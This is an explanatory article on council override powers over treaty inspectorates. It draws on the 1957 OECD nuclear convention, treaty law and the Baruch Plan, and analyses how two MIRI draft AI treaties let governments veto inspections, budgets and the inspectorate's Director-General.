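# Political override powers over independent AI inspection bodies in international agreements

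## What an override power is, and whether a treaty can grant one

An inspectorate is a technical body that checks whether states keep an international agreement. Its staff visit sites, run monitoring equipment or analyse records. The inspectorate usually answers to a political council of government representatives, such as an executive council, a board of governors or the UN Security Council. An override power is the council's power to stop, suspend, renew or end the inspectorate's work, or to reverse its decisions. Governments have set up such inspectorates for nuclear material, chemical weapons and the disarmament of Iraq. Published drafts of a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) similarly pair a technical body with a council.

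The states parties, which are the states that have joined the agreement, set up both bodies. They write the agreement, pay for it and admit the inspectors to their territory, and their diplomats fill the seats on the council. A government can therefore host the inspectors and also help supervise them. Most of the difficulty with override powers comes from this double role.

### Why governments want independent inspectors and a way to stop them

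Suppose two rival states agree to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Neither will take the other's word that it is complying. Inspectors employed by the rival look like spies, and a report of no violations proves nothing if the inspected government can tell the inspectors what to find. Each government therefore wants inspectors the other cannot control, and because the arrangement has to be mutual, each must accept inspectors it cannot control either. This also benefits an honest government, because a clean report helps it only if everyone knows it could not have written the report itself.

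But the same inspectors will also enter a government's own data centres. They may learn commercial or military secrets and pass them on. They may mistakenly accuse a country of cheating, which is dangerous between rivals. The technology may change until the inspections measure the wrong thing, while the staff still have jobs to protect. A government therefore wants somebody answerable to it who can halt the inspections. A government that is cheating wants this too, and will give the same reasons in public. No voting rule can separate the two motives, so the drafters have to choose a rule knowing that both kinds of government will use it.

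European governments faced this trade-off when they created a nuclear inspectorate to make sure that joint civil projects served no military purpose. The OECD's *Convention on the Establishment of a Security Control in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (1957) gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that the work required, but it also required a warrant for every inspection. A Control Bureau with one representative of each government issued the warrants, normally by majority vote. The host government learned in advance that inspectors were coming but not which facilities they would visit. If somebody resisted, the Bureau could ask the president of an independent tribunal for a second warrant, and the president had three days to decide. A supervising Steering Committee of governments could cut off supplies to an offender or demand the return of materials if two-thirds of its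 members agreed, not counting the member from the state where the offence took place. The committee's other decisions under the Convention had to be unanimous.

This short treaty has different rules for visiting a site, forcing entry, punishing an offender and everything else. We therefore have to ask which decisions an agreement lets the council override, and by what vote, rather than just whether it grants an override power.

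### The ways to override an inspectorate

The narrowest override blocks a single inspection and lets other work continue. This matters most for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site that one state requests against another, because even a few days of argument may give the suspected state time to remove evidence.

A council can also reverse a technical decision after the inspectors have made it. It might set aside a finding that a state broke the rules, remove a site from the inspection list or substitute a weaker method of measurement. Reversing one finding damages later reports as much as the reversed one, because outsiders can no longer tell whether a report gives the inspectors' view or the council's.

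Suspension temporarily halts some or all of the inspectorate's work. The inspectorate keeps its staff and legal rights, at least on paper, and can resume work without being set up again. But a suspension with no end date can last for decades if nobody has to vote to renew it. On 14 October 1976, the Steering Committee of the 1957 nuclear inspectorate suspended its control regulations "until further notice". The OECD still printed that notice in its 2018 edition of the Convention, 42 years later, beside a list of sixteen governments that remained parties. The notice gives no reason, but duplication is a likely one. By the 1970s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and from Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, covered much of the same ground, so the halt may have had little effect.

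Termination permanently ends the inspectorate or its mandate. A council can do this by vote or, if the mandate has a fixed term, by not voting to renew it before it expires. An open-ended mandate continues until the council votes to end it.

The council can also override the inspectorate without changing its mandate, either by removing the Director-General, who heads the inspectorate or the organisation it belongs to, or by withholding money. The ordinary powers to appoint staff and approve budgets are enough for this, so leaving override powers out of a treaty does not remove them. Judges may later rule against a dismissal, as an international administrative tribunal did in 2003 in the case of the head of the chemical weapons organisation, but by then someone else has the job. Without a travel budget, an inspectorate can carry out few inspections even if it has full rights of access.

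### How the default outcome decides whom a veto helps

In a hypothetical council of five states, A to E, each has a veto, the power to block a decision that the others support. Inspectors have been investigating E, which wants the inspectorate abolished. The other four want it to continue.

If the mandate is open-ended, the council needs five votes to close the inspectorate. E has only its own vote for closure, so the inspectorate survives. If the mandate is fixed-term, the council needs five votes to renew it. E votes no, so the inspectorate closes on the expiry date. The governments want the same things in both cases, and only the default outcome differs. The default outcome is what happens to the inspectorate or the inspection if the council fails to reach a decision, and a veto helps whichever government prefers that outcome.

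The effect weakens as the council needs fewer votes to act. The table shows how many states must refuse to support the inspectorate, or vote against it, before the inspectorate closes.

| Votes the council needs to act | States needed to close an open-ended inspectorate | States needed to close a fixed-term inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 (every state has a veto) | 5 | 1 |

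If a council of *n* states needs *q* votes to act, it takes *q* states to close an open-ended body and *n* − *q* + 1 to close a fixed-term one by refusing to renew it. When a bare majority is enough and every state votes, the type of mandate makes no difference. It can matter when a state abstains. If two states support the inspectorate, two oppose it and one abstains, a fixed-term mandate lapses but an open-ended one continues.

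An open-ended mandate is not always the better design. Suppose the inspectors really are leaking secrets to A. Even if the other four governments want to close the inspectorate, A alone can keep it open. A fixed term protects against an inspectorate that goes wrong, but it also lets any single member end a good one by vetoing its renewal. Taking away the vote of the state under inspection, as the 1957 Convention did for penalties, prevents the crudest abuse. But if every other member keeps its veto, E can still block renewal by persuading one of them to use it.

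Budgets and appointments also have defaults, which drafters can easily overlook. If the council must approve the money each year, an open-ended inspectorate is in practice on a one-year term, because a budget deadlock stops its work just as a refusal to renew would. A similar problem arises if a Director-General's term runs out before the council agrees on a successor. The default also matters for single inspections. A state under suspicion needs many more votes to block an inspection if it goes ahead unless the council stops it than if the inspectors must wait for approval.

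### What the law of treaties allows

States may write any of these powers into a treaty. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which a UN conference adopted in 1969 and which came into force in January 1980, sets rules for ending and suspending treaties (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). Article 54 allows a treaty to end, or a party to leave it, as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 57 allows a treaty to be suspended, for every party or for one, under either of the same conditions.

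A treaty can grant an override power, because states that may agree in a treaty's own provisions on how the whole treaty stops may also agree on how one body under it stops. They may leave that decision to a council, voting by whatever majority they choose. The limit is Article 53, which makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it. Pausing inspections is far from such a conflict. Without a clause on the matter, governments that want to stop inspections need the consent of all the parties, including whichever state most wants them to continue.

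Articles 54 and 57 cover stopping a treaty, which is different from stopping only its inspections. Parties that suspend a treaty do not have to perform it towards each other during the suspension. If a council suspends only the inspectorate, the parties must still keep to every limit in the treaty but lose the means of checking compliance. Article 44 is a reason to write this narrower power into the treaty. Unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise, a party with a right to suspend can use it only on the whole treaty, not on the inspections alone.

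Article 72 also requires the parties to refrain, during a suspension, from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. For an inspectorate, the equivalent would be to leave the seals and cameras in place and keep the records. Since the article deals with suspended treaties, an agreement that allows its council to suspend only the inspections should state this duty explicitly.

A lawful halt also limits how the other parties may respond. Under Article 60, if one state violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the others may unanimously suspend or end the treaty. In some cases a single party may suspend it for itself, including when a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all of them, as is broadly true of most arms control treaties. A state that refuses to admit inspectors probably commits such a breach. But if it persuades the council to halt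 the inspections under an override clause, it has not breached the treaty, and its rivals cannot use Article 60 to release themselves on that ground. States that expect to lose such a vote would therefore want a separate right to leave. Leaving does not override the inspectorate, because it continues to inspect the remaining parties.

Relying on these rules to fill gaps in an AI agreement carries some risk, because the United States signed the Vienna Convention in April 1970 but has never ratified it. American officials accept much of it as customary law, which binds states without their signature, but a claim based on custom is easier to contest than one based on a treaty clause.

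The UN Security Council also has an override that treaty drafters cannot remove. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. Those Charter obligations include carrying out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council can order states to do something that another treaty forbids, or to stop doing something that it requires.

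In 1992 Libya claimed a right under an aviation treaty to try at home two men accused of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. The Security Council adopted Resolution 748, by ten votes with five abstentions, imposing sanctions unless Libya met its demands. Two weeks later the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, refused Libya interim protection. The judges reasoned that, at first sight, the duty to obey the resolution prevailed over the aviation treaty. They never gave a final ruling on the point, because the parties dropped the case in 2003.

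In principle, the Security Council could order UN members to halt inspections under an AI agreement even if the agreement gave nobody that power. The agreement would remain in force, but the order would override the duty to admit inspectors for as long as it stood. In practice, any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could veto the order.

### Bodies that a treaty names and bodies that a council creates

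How easily a council can close an inspectorate also depends on how the inspectorate was created. If the treaty itself names the body, the council normally cannot abolish it, because the council's own powers come from the same treaty. The parties have to amend the treaty, and many treaties set the majority needed to do so. If a treaty does not, Article 40 of the Vienna Convention applies, and an amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it. The old inspection duties then continue, at least on paper, between that party and the others.

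A council that creates a body by its own decision can normally close it by another decision. The nuclear arrangements of 1957 included both a treaty and a council decision. On 20 December, the day the governments signed the Convention on inspections, the Council of the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, forerunner of the OECD, created a European Nuclear Energy Agency by its own decision. The Agency's Statute has remained a Council decision, and the Council has changed it repeatedly. Tractatenblad (1977), the Dutch government's treaty series, reprints the decision of 12 October 1976 by which the Council brought in the United States and amended the Statute, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) lists further updates by the Council in 1978, 1992 and 1995.

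The inspectorate's powers, by contrast, were in the Convention, and no decision of the Council could delete them. The Steering Committee halted the inspectorate in 1976 without changing the text. The Convention has no clause on suspending the inspectorate as a whole, but the committee had a general competence to take "all decisions necessary for the application" of the Convention, and the power to approve the security regulations, normally by unanimity. It seems that a loosely worded competence is enough to halt a treaty body when no government objects, but it would be a poor basis for doing so in a dispute.

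However, a body created by a council is not always more fragile than one named in a treaty. The council has to vote to close it, so if every member has a veto and the body's mandate is open-ended, one government can keep it open for years. A body named in a treaty can be very fragile if the treaty gives it a fixed term.

### Can a council bind itself to a body it created?

In 1954, the International Court of Justice rejected several governments' argument that a body cannot give orders to a council that can abolish it.

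In 1949, the UN General Assembly set up an Administrative Tribunal to hear complaints from UN staff about their employment. By 1953, the Tribunal had awarded compensation in eleven cases arising from anti-communist investigations of UN staff in the United States, and the Secretary-General asked the Assembly for $179,420 to pay it. Some governments, including the United States, maintained that the Assembly could refuse. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it had the right to refuse "on any grounds". In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the Court answered by nine votes to three that the Assembly had no such right.

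The judges first considered what kind of body the Assembly had created. Under its Statute, the Tribunal gave judgments that were "final and without appeal" and settled disputes about its own competence. It could order the Secretary-General to rescind a decision. The Assembly could not dismiss a Tribunal member unless all the other members thought that person unfit to continue. From these features the judges concluded that the Tribunal was an independent court, not an advisory committee. A court's judgment binds the parties to the case. The parties here were the staff member and the United Nations as an organisation, and since the Assembly is an organ of the United Nations, the judgment bound the Assembly too.

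The objecting governments pointed out that the Charter has no provision for creating a tribunal. The judges held that the power was implied, because the UN is immune from suit in national courts and its staff would otherwise have had no court to go to. The governments also argued that the Assembly has the final say over the budget. The judges answered that the power to approve a budget does not include a power to refuse to pay debts the organisation already owes. The governments' most general objection was that a subordinate body cannot bind its creator. The judges replied that national parliaments commonly create courts whose decisions bind them. In their view, whether the Tribunal could bind the Assembly depended on the Assembly's intention in creating it and the nature of the work the Assembly gave it, not on whether it was called subsidiary or subordinate.

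Yet the same judges accepted that the Assembly could abolish the Tribunal by repealing its Statute, or amend the Statute to provide for review of future decisions. The Assembly added a review procedure in 1955, then closed the Tribunal at the end of 2009 and replaced it with a two-level system.

The 1954 advisory opinion has no binding force, but it is good authority that a council may create a body whose rulings it must then obey. In an AI agreement, the closest parallel would be a judicial body such as an appeals tribunal, which the 1957 Convention had, with seven independent judges. The opinion applies much less closely to inspectors, because the International Court of Justice relied on the Tribunal being a court. An inspector's report that a data centre holds more chips than its owner declared is a finding of fact. It has no parties, and it is final only if the treaty makes it so. A council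 that ignored such a report might be acting foolishly or breaching the agreement's terms, but the 1954 opinion would not prevent it from doing so. Drafters who want findings to bind the council have to write that into the treaty.

The opinion also does little to protect an inspectorate from being abolished or defunded. The judges plainly allowed abolition. The opinion does require payment of obligations already incurred. By that reasoning, a council would have to pay salaries due and contracts signed, but could still decline to fund next year's inspections.

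The majority held that nobody but the Tribunal could review its judgments unless a legal instrument expressly said so. Judge Winiarski voted with them but did not fully accept this point. In his view, a party may refuse to carry out a legally void judgment even where no procedure exists for deciding whether it is void. A government under suspicion will first complain that the inspectors exceeded their mandate, and on Winiarski's approach it could act on that complaint before anyone had ruled on it. An agreement can prevent this by naming in advance who decides such complaints. The majority gave a reason for not choosing the political organ. They wrote that the Assembly could hardly act as a judge, especially when the United Nations was itself a party to the dispute. A council on which the inspected state has a seat is in a similar position.

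## What current AI treaty drafts say

As of late November 2026, no international body inspects AI development, although calls for one grew during the autumn. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a statement endorsed by 22 political leaders. The leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The statement is not binding, and Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), did not find the United States, China, Britain or France among the signatories. On 13 October, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They also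 want it to keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), from the news agency Report. Both proposals leave governments to design the institution and decide who could stop its work.

The United States and China have agreed on much less. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. VOA (2026) reported that the channel was still not operating in mid-November and that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. A working channel would let one government ask the other about an incident, but it would not let that government verify the answer.

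When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement the next day (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

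### Two drafts and their councils

Private authors have gone much further than governments in working out who would control AI inspectors. Two of the most detailed texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a reworked version, followed that November. It keeps most of the earlier draft's limits on AI but changes who controls the inspectors.

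Both drafts aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built safely. They limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips must be in a declared, monitored facility.

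The September draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs. All the parties sit in a Conference, which sets policy and adopts the budget. A 15-member Executive Council is the political council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council sit on it by right, and the other ten members are elected for two-year terms. A Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, carries out inspections.

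The November draft has no Conference. Its Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and it must reach consensus on "proactive" decisions, a term the draft does not define. The inspectorate is a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General, but it mostly coordinates checks that the parties carry out themselves. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

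| Decision | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a challenge inspection | Majority of the 15-member council | The United States and China |
| Keep an emergency change after 30 days | Majority of council members present and voting | The United States and China |
| Appoint or recall the Director-General | Two-thirds of the council | The United States and China |
| Adopt the budget | Conference of all parties, no majority specified | The United States and China |
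| Overturn a decision of the inspectorate | No individual veto | The United States or China |
| Amend the agreement | All parties | The United States and China |

The September draft states that it was not written by policymakers or experts in international law, and MIRI presents both texts as illustrations, so some gaps are to be expected. They are still worth finding because negotiators who started from either text would inherit them.

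### A challenge inspection of a council member

Suppose American intelligence officers suspect that China is running an undeclared data centre inside a military base, and the United States requests a challenge inspection.

Under the September draft, eight of the fifteen council members must approve the inspection request. China can vote, because nothing bars a member from voting on an inspection of its own territory, and it could defeat the request if seven other members voted no or abstained. China and five others could also block the inspection by staying away, because the council cannot act without a quorum of two-thirds, or ten members. The draft has no rule for what happens if the council lacks a quorum.

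If the council approves, China must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles as they leave. But China must also approve the members of the inspection team. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would settle the team's membership in advance if every state cooperated. Neither draft covers a state that approves nobody or that withdraws its approval once a request arrives. A government that has lost the council vote could still delay the inspection by objecting to the proposed inspectors.

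Under the November draft, China could block a challenge inspection on its own, because an inspection requires consensus on the council, which means both the United States and China must agree. If the site were in a third country, that country would have no vote, but either the United States or China could block the inspection. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could raise a formal dispute, but disputes go to the same council, where China could presumably block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

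MIRI modelled these challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Both drafts instead require approval before an inspection can go ahead. This change has a modest effect in a 15-member council that decides by majority, but in a two-member council that decides by consensus, it lets either member block any challenge inspection.

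A great power could physically turn inspectors away under any treaty. Under the September draft, China would breach the treaty if it did so after the council had approved the inspection. The November draft would let China refuse lawfully by withholding its consent in the council. The United States would know of the refusal, which is some evidence, but would have no breach to respond to.

The council could also stop challenge inspections by lowering the yearly cap on them. Both drafts allow at most 20 a year in any one party's territory, and both let the council change that number but set no minimum. Under the September draft, a bare majority could set the cap at zero, which would in effect suspend challenge inspections, although the clause was probably meant for small adjustments. The November draft requires consensus to change the cap, so neither state could lower it alone, though neither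 would need to lower it to stop inspections.

### An emergency change to a training limit

Suppose researchers discover how to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the permitted maximum. Both drafts allow the Director-General to lower the limit to 10²³ FLOP immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The lower limit expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. If the council does nothing, training the dangerous model would again fall within the limit.

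The Director-General's emergency power lets the inspectorate tighten a limit first, but the change lapses after a month unless it is approved, which favours whoever wants the looser limit. Under the September draft, the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus and then votes, and a majority of those present and voting can keep the change. If ten members attend and all vote, six can keep it and five can end it. Under the November draft, either the United States or China can end it by withholding approval.

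As a second safeguard, the November draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the facility, for any run above 10²² FLOP. If China let the emergency limit lapse, American inspectors could still refuse to approve any declared Chinese run that used the new method, and Chinese inspectors could do the same to American runs. These mutual vetoes over training make a veto over the emergency limit much less dangerous, but they don't cover undeclared runs.

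The September draft offers less protection here. The agency must approve training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend this deadline any number of times by sending notice, though the developer's government can appeal to the Director-General or the council about excessive delay. The agency may also pause a run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. These safeguards depend on the agency having enough staff to respond.

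It is unclear whether the November draft guarantees the 30 days. The emergency clause provides for them without qualification, but another clause gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and sets no waiting period. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". On that reading, China could cancel the lower limit on the first day. Neither draft settles whether a Director-General may reissue an emergency change once it has lapsed. If reissuing is allowed, a Director-General could keep a limit in place month after month against the council's wishes.

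The individual veto in the November draft also applies to decisions other than limits. For example, the technical body can order a developer to pause a training run that shows dangerous behaviour, but if the run is American, the United States could veto the order. China's inspectors could have refused to approve the run before it began, but the draft gives them no right to withdraw approval afterwards. Owners must also switch off their chips if the technical body assesses that it cannot verify how the chips are being used. The draft does not specify whether such an assessment is a "decision" that a council member can veto. If it is, a state could veto the assessment and keep the chips running.

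### Recall of the Director-General

In both drafts, the council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the Director-General during a term. Neither draft requires the council to give a reason or hold a hearing, and neither provides an appeal.

Under the September draft, recalling a Director-General takes a two-thirds majority, or ten votes if all fifteen members take part. The five permanent members would need the votes of five elected members to recall one, and they could not stop a recall supported by all ten elected members. The draft does not specify whether the majority is two-thirds of the members present. If it is, seven votes could be enough at a meeting with a bare quorum.

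The November draft protects the Director-General better during the term. Dismissal is a proactive decision that needs both the United States and China, so a state under investigation cannot remove the head of the inspectorate by itself. This protection ends with the term, because renewing the appointment or choosing a successor also requires both states, and either could leave the post empty by refusing every candidate. Under the September draft, six members could leave it empty by denying every candidate the necessary ten votes.

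Neither draft provides for an acting head or keeps the outgoing one in office until a successor arrives. A vacancy would disrupt more than administration, because only the Director-General can make emergency changes, and the inspectorate proposes updates to its technical rules through the same office. The prospect of reappointment may also influence a Director-General long before the post falls vacant, since anyone who wants a second term under the November draft has to avoid offending either of the two governments that the inspectorate most needs to watch.

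### A budget deadlock

Under the September draft, the council recommends a budget and the Conference adopts it. Every party has one vote in the Conference, so neither the United States nor China could block the budget alone if a majority were enough. But the draft sets voting majorities only for the council and specifies just a quorum for the Conference. If the parties decided by consensus, as many international conferences do, any one of them could hold up the budget.

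The September draft has no penalty for states that fall behind on their share of the budget. It divides the costs on a scale derived from the United Nations scale, on which the United States and China are the two largest contributors. A large contributor could do considerable harm by withholding payment, without having to win a vote, though the other parties could make up part of the shortfall.

The November draft leaves the budget much more exposed. The council adopts the budget by consensus, and only council members pay assessed contributions. With a council of two, either state can block the budget or withhold its share, and no other party has to replace the money. If the members fail to agree, "the proposed changes are not adopted". The draft does not establish that last year's budget then stays in force, although a new budget is arguably a change to the old one. In the first year, there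 would be no old budget to continue. A sentence extending the previous budget until the council adopts another would close the gap, as long as the members were willing to keep paying.

### Can either council suspend or close the inspectorate?

Neither draft expressly grants a power to suspend or dissolve the inspectorate. Both agreements have unlimited duration, so the inspectorate's mandate has no end date. Because the treaty text establishes the inspectorate, abolishing it would require an amendment.

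The two drafts differ sharply on who can amend them. Under the September draft, any party may propose an amendment, a third of the parties must support considering it, and all parties must accept it. A quicker route applies if the council recommends the amendment, which then takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days. On either route, one small state could keep the agency in existence if it objected in time, even if every other party wanted to abolish it.

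Under the November draft, an amendment takes effect when the council reaches consensus. The council must send the proposal to all parties with an explanation, but parties outside the council have no vote. The United States and China could therefore abolish the technical body together, though neither could do so alone. The remaining parties could only accept this or withdraw. The Vienna Convention's default rule on amendments would not apply, because the draft sets its own.

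A council might also claim that it can suspend inspections without an amendment. The September draft gives the council oversight of the Technical Secretariat and lets it decide by majority on anything not otherwise listed, so eight members could argue that oversight includes ordering a halt. The supervisors of the 1957 European nuclear inspectorate stopped its work under similarly general wording, apparently without objection from any government. A government that objected under the September draft would have a strong case, because the parties accept "continuous" on-site verification in the treaty itself, and the council's general powers do not obviously allow it to override that.

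Under the November draft, formally suspending the inspectorate would require both states' agreement, but either state could achieve much of the same effect alone by repeatedly vetoing the technical body's decisions, blocking the budget and refusing to appoint a Director-General. The draft does not limit how often a member may use its veto or require it to give reasons. The inspectorate would still exist in law, and a government could insist that it had never voted for suspension.

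In both drafts, only the Director-General, who heads the inspectorate, has an express power to close any part of it. The Director-General can create and disband technical divisions, including, if the text is read literally, the division that verifies how chips are used. This was presumably meant as an ordinary management power, but it gives a council another reason to care about whom it appoints. Under the September draft, the Director-General could use this power without asking the council first.

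Each party may also withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Neither draft removes a departing state from the council during the notice period. Under the November draft, if the United States or China withdrew, it would keep its veto over the technical body for the whole year in which that body is supposed to certify that state's disarmament. After it left, a council that had not expanded would have one remaining member, which could apparently make consensus decisions alone.

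If the inspectorate stopped working, the consequences for AI developers would depend on the default in each clause. Under the September draft, training runs up to 10²⁴ FLOP would go ahead 30 days after the developer's government reported them, because nobody would be there to respond. Under the November draft, they could not start without written approval from both states' inspectors. Both drafts require chip factories to halt production where monitoring is not in place. A government that disabled the inspectorate by withholding money would therefore have to stop its own chip production, which might deter it. The obligation's effectiveness depends on how well the other parties can detect continued production.

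### Why MIRI included the veto, and its hedge

Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council partly on grounds of power. Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, and no agreement would work without them. States with large economies and armies will join only if an agreement suits their security interests. A small council also makes the agreement easier to change, because fewer governments have to consent. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the council later, and each would presumably get a veto too.

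They also think political review is worth having because overzealous officials in the inspectorate might impose "misguided restrictions" that burden the public for little benefit. They argue that consensus makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure, because nobody can relax a limit unless the whole council agrees.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the consensus rule can also prevent the council from tightening a limit. The authors cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in three years what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. A fixed limit would therefore become looser every year, and a state that wanted this could block any revision. The agreement would ban the research behind such progress, so the real rate should be lower. But the authors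 expect that some progress may continue despite the ban, which is one reason they give the technical body the power to propose new limits.

In case the inspectorate is blocked, the November draft lets the United States and China each run an independent verification effort using its own intelligence agencies. The technical body must give both states everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. According to the draft, both governments would insist on relying on their own analysis anyway, and the redundancy is valuable.

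The hedge works well against one kind of override, the veto of a conclusion. If China vetoed a conclusion that one of its declared data centres was breaking the rules, American analysts would still have the underlying data and could reach their own conclusion. The draft gives other parties no equivalent right to the data, so a government without a large intelligence service would have to decide whether to believe the Americans or the Chinese.

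It works less well for hidden sites, where challenge inspections matter most. The paper estimates that intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. It treats detection of those with 1,000 as uncertain and says that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. By its figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand would need about 12 days, if the work divided perfectly among them. A data centre too small for satellites to identify with confidence could therefore exceed the limit within weeks. The draft protects and shelters whistleblowers, who might reveal such a site. Without a whistleblower, someone would have to inspect the site, and the government that owns it can veto the inspection.

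The parallel efforts also partly depend on the technical body they are meant to back up, because states send their declarations and chip registers to that body, which passes them on. If it closed for lack of money, the United States and China would keep their satellites and their right to have inspectors at approved training runs, but they would need another way to exchange declarations, which the draft does not provide.

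If suspicion remained after a blocked inspection, both drafts would allow a state to act on its own. A party with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military attacks on AI hardware. It does not need the council's permission, but the actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies the state must first try measures such as sanctions. If these conditions were met, the United States could bomb a suspected Chinese data centre without China's consent, although it would need that consent to inspect the site. The council would review the attack afterwards, and under the November draft the United States could probably veto a finding that it had acted wrongly.

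## Nuclear inspection, from the Baruch Plan to the IAEA Board of Governors

In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it argued with the Soviet Union over a veto much like the one that MIRI's November draft gives the United States and China. A UN Atomic Energy Commission of twelve governments was trying to agree on controls for atomic energy. The United States wanted no state to be able to veto the punishment of violators, while the Soviet Union insisted that punishment belonged to the Security Council, where it had a veto. The two never agreed, and ten years later governments settled for a more modest inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has worked under a political council for almost seventy years.

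### The 1946 dispute over who could block a punishment

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented his plan on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic work dangerous to world security and would license and inspect everything else. This would have made inspection easier, because an inspector who found anyone other than the authority running a dangerous plant would have found a violation, without having to work out what the plant was for.

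Baruch wanted the agreement to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or wilfully interfering with its work. But under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the Commission. His main reason was the risk of delay. Once the authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and a long debate in the Council would use up that time. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

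Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order in his reply five days later. He proposed first an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, as the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), cabled to Washington. Controls could follow afterward. Gromyko set out his objections most fully the next February, at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He accused the Americans of trying to preserve their monopoly and of using continued bomb production to pressure other countries. He also argued that removing the veto would contradict Article 27 of the Charter and would base the whole system on the assumption that the great powers were the likely violators.

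That last complaint has some force as a diplomatic objection but little as an argument about design, because in 1947 the great powers were the states best placed to build a bomb. Gromyko agreed that violators must be punished and called the fear that a veto might protect them groundless, but he did not explain how the Council would punish a permanent member that used its veto.

In the same speech he made a concession that mattered more in the long run. He accepted that the inspection body could follow its own rules and, "in appropriate cases", decide by majority. Warren Austin, the American representative, answered that the disagreement had narrowed to whether the Soviet Union would accept enforcement that did not depend solely on the Security Council. Both governments accepted that inspectors might work without a veto over their decisions, but they remained far apart on punishment. Under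 the Soviet proposal, no action would follow if the permanent members disagreed, which would benefit any of the five that cheated or had an ally that did.

The Soviet concession on inspection was partly tactical. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center) describes its origin, drawing on Stalin's papers. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov then suggested special inspection bodies inside the Security Council system, and Stalin approved the idea on 9 November.

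### Why the talks failed

The Commission adopted a report based on the American plan on 30 December 1946. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to the cable *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946). But the report had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, which objected to losing its veto, could use that veto to block the plan. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate went on into 1948.

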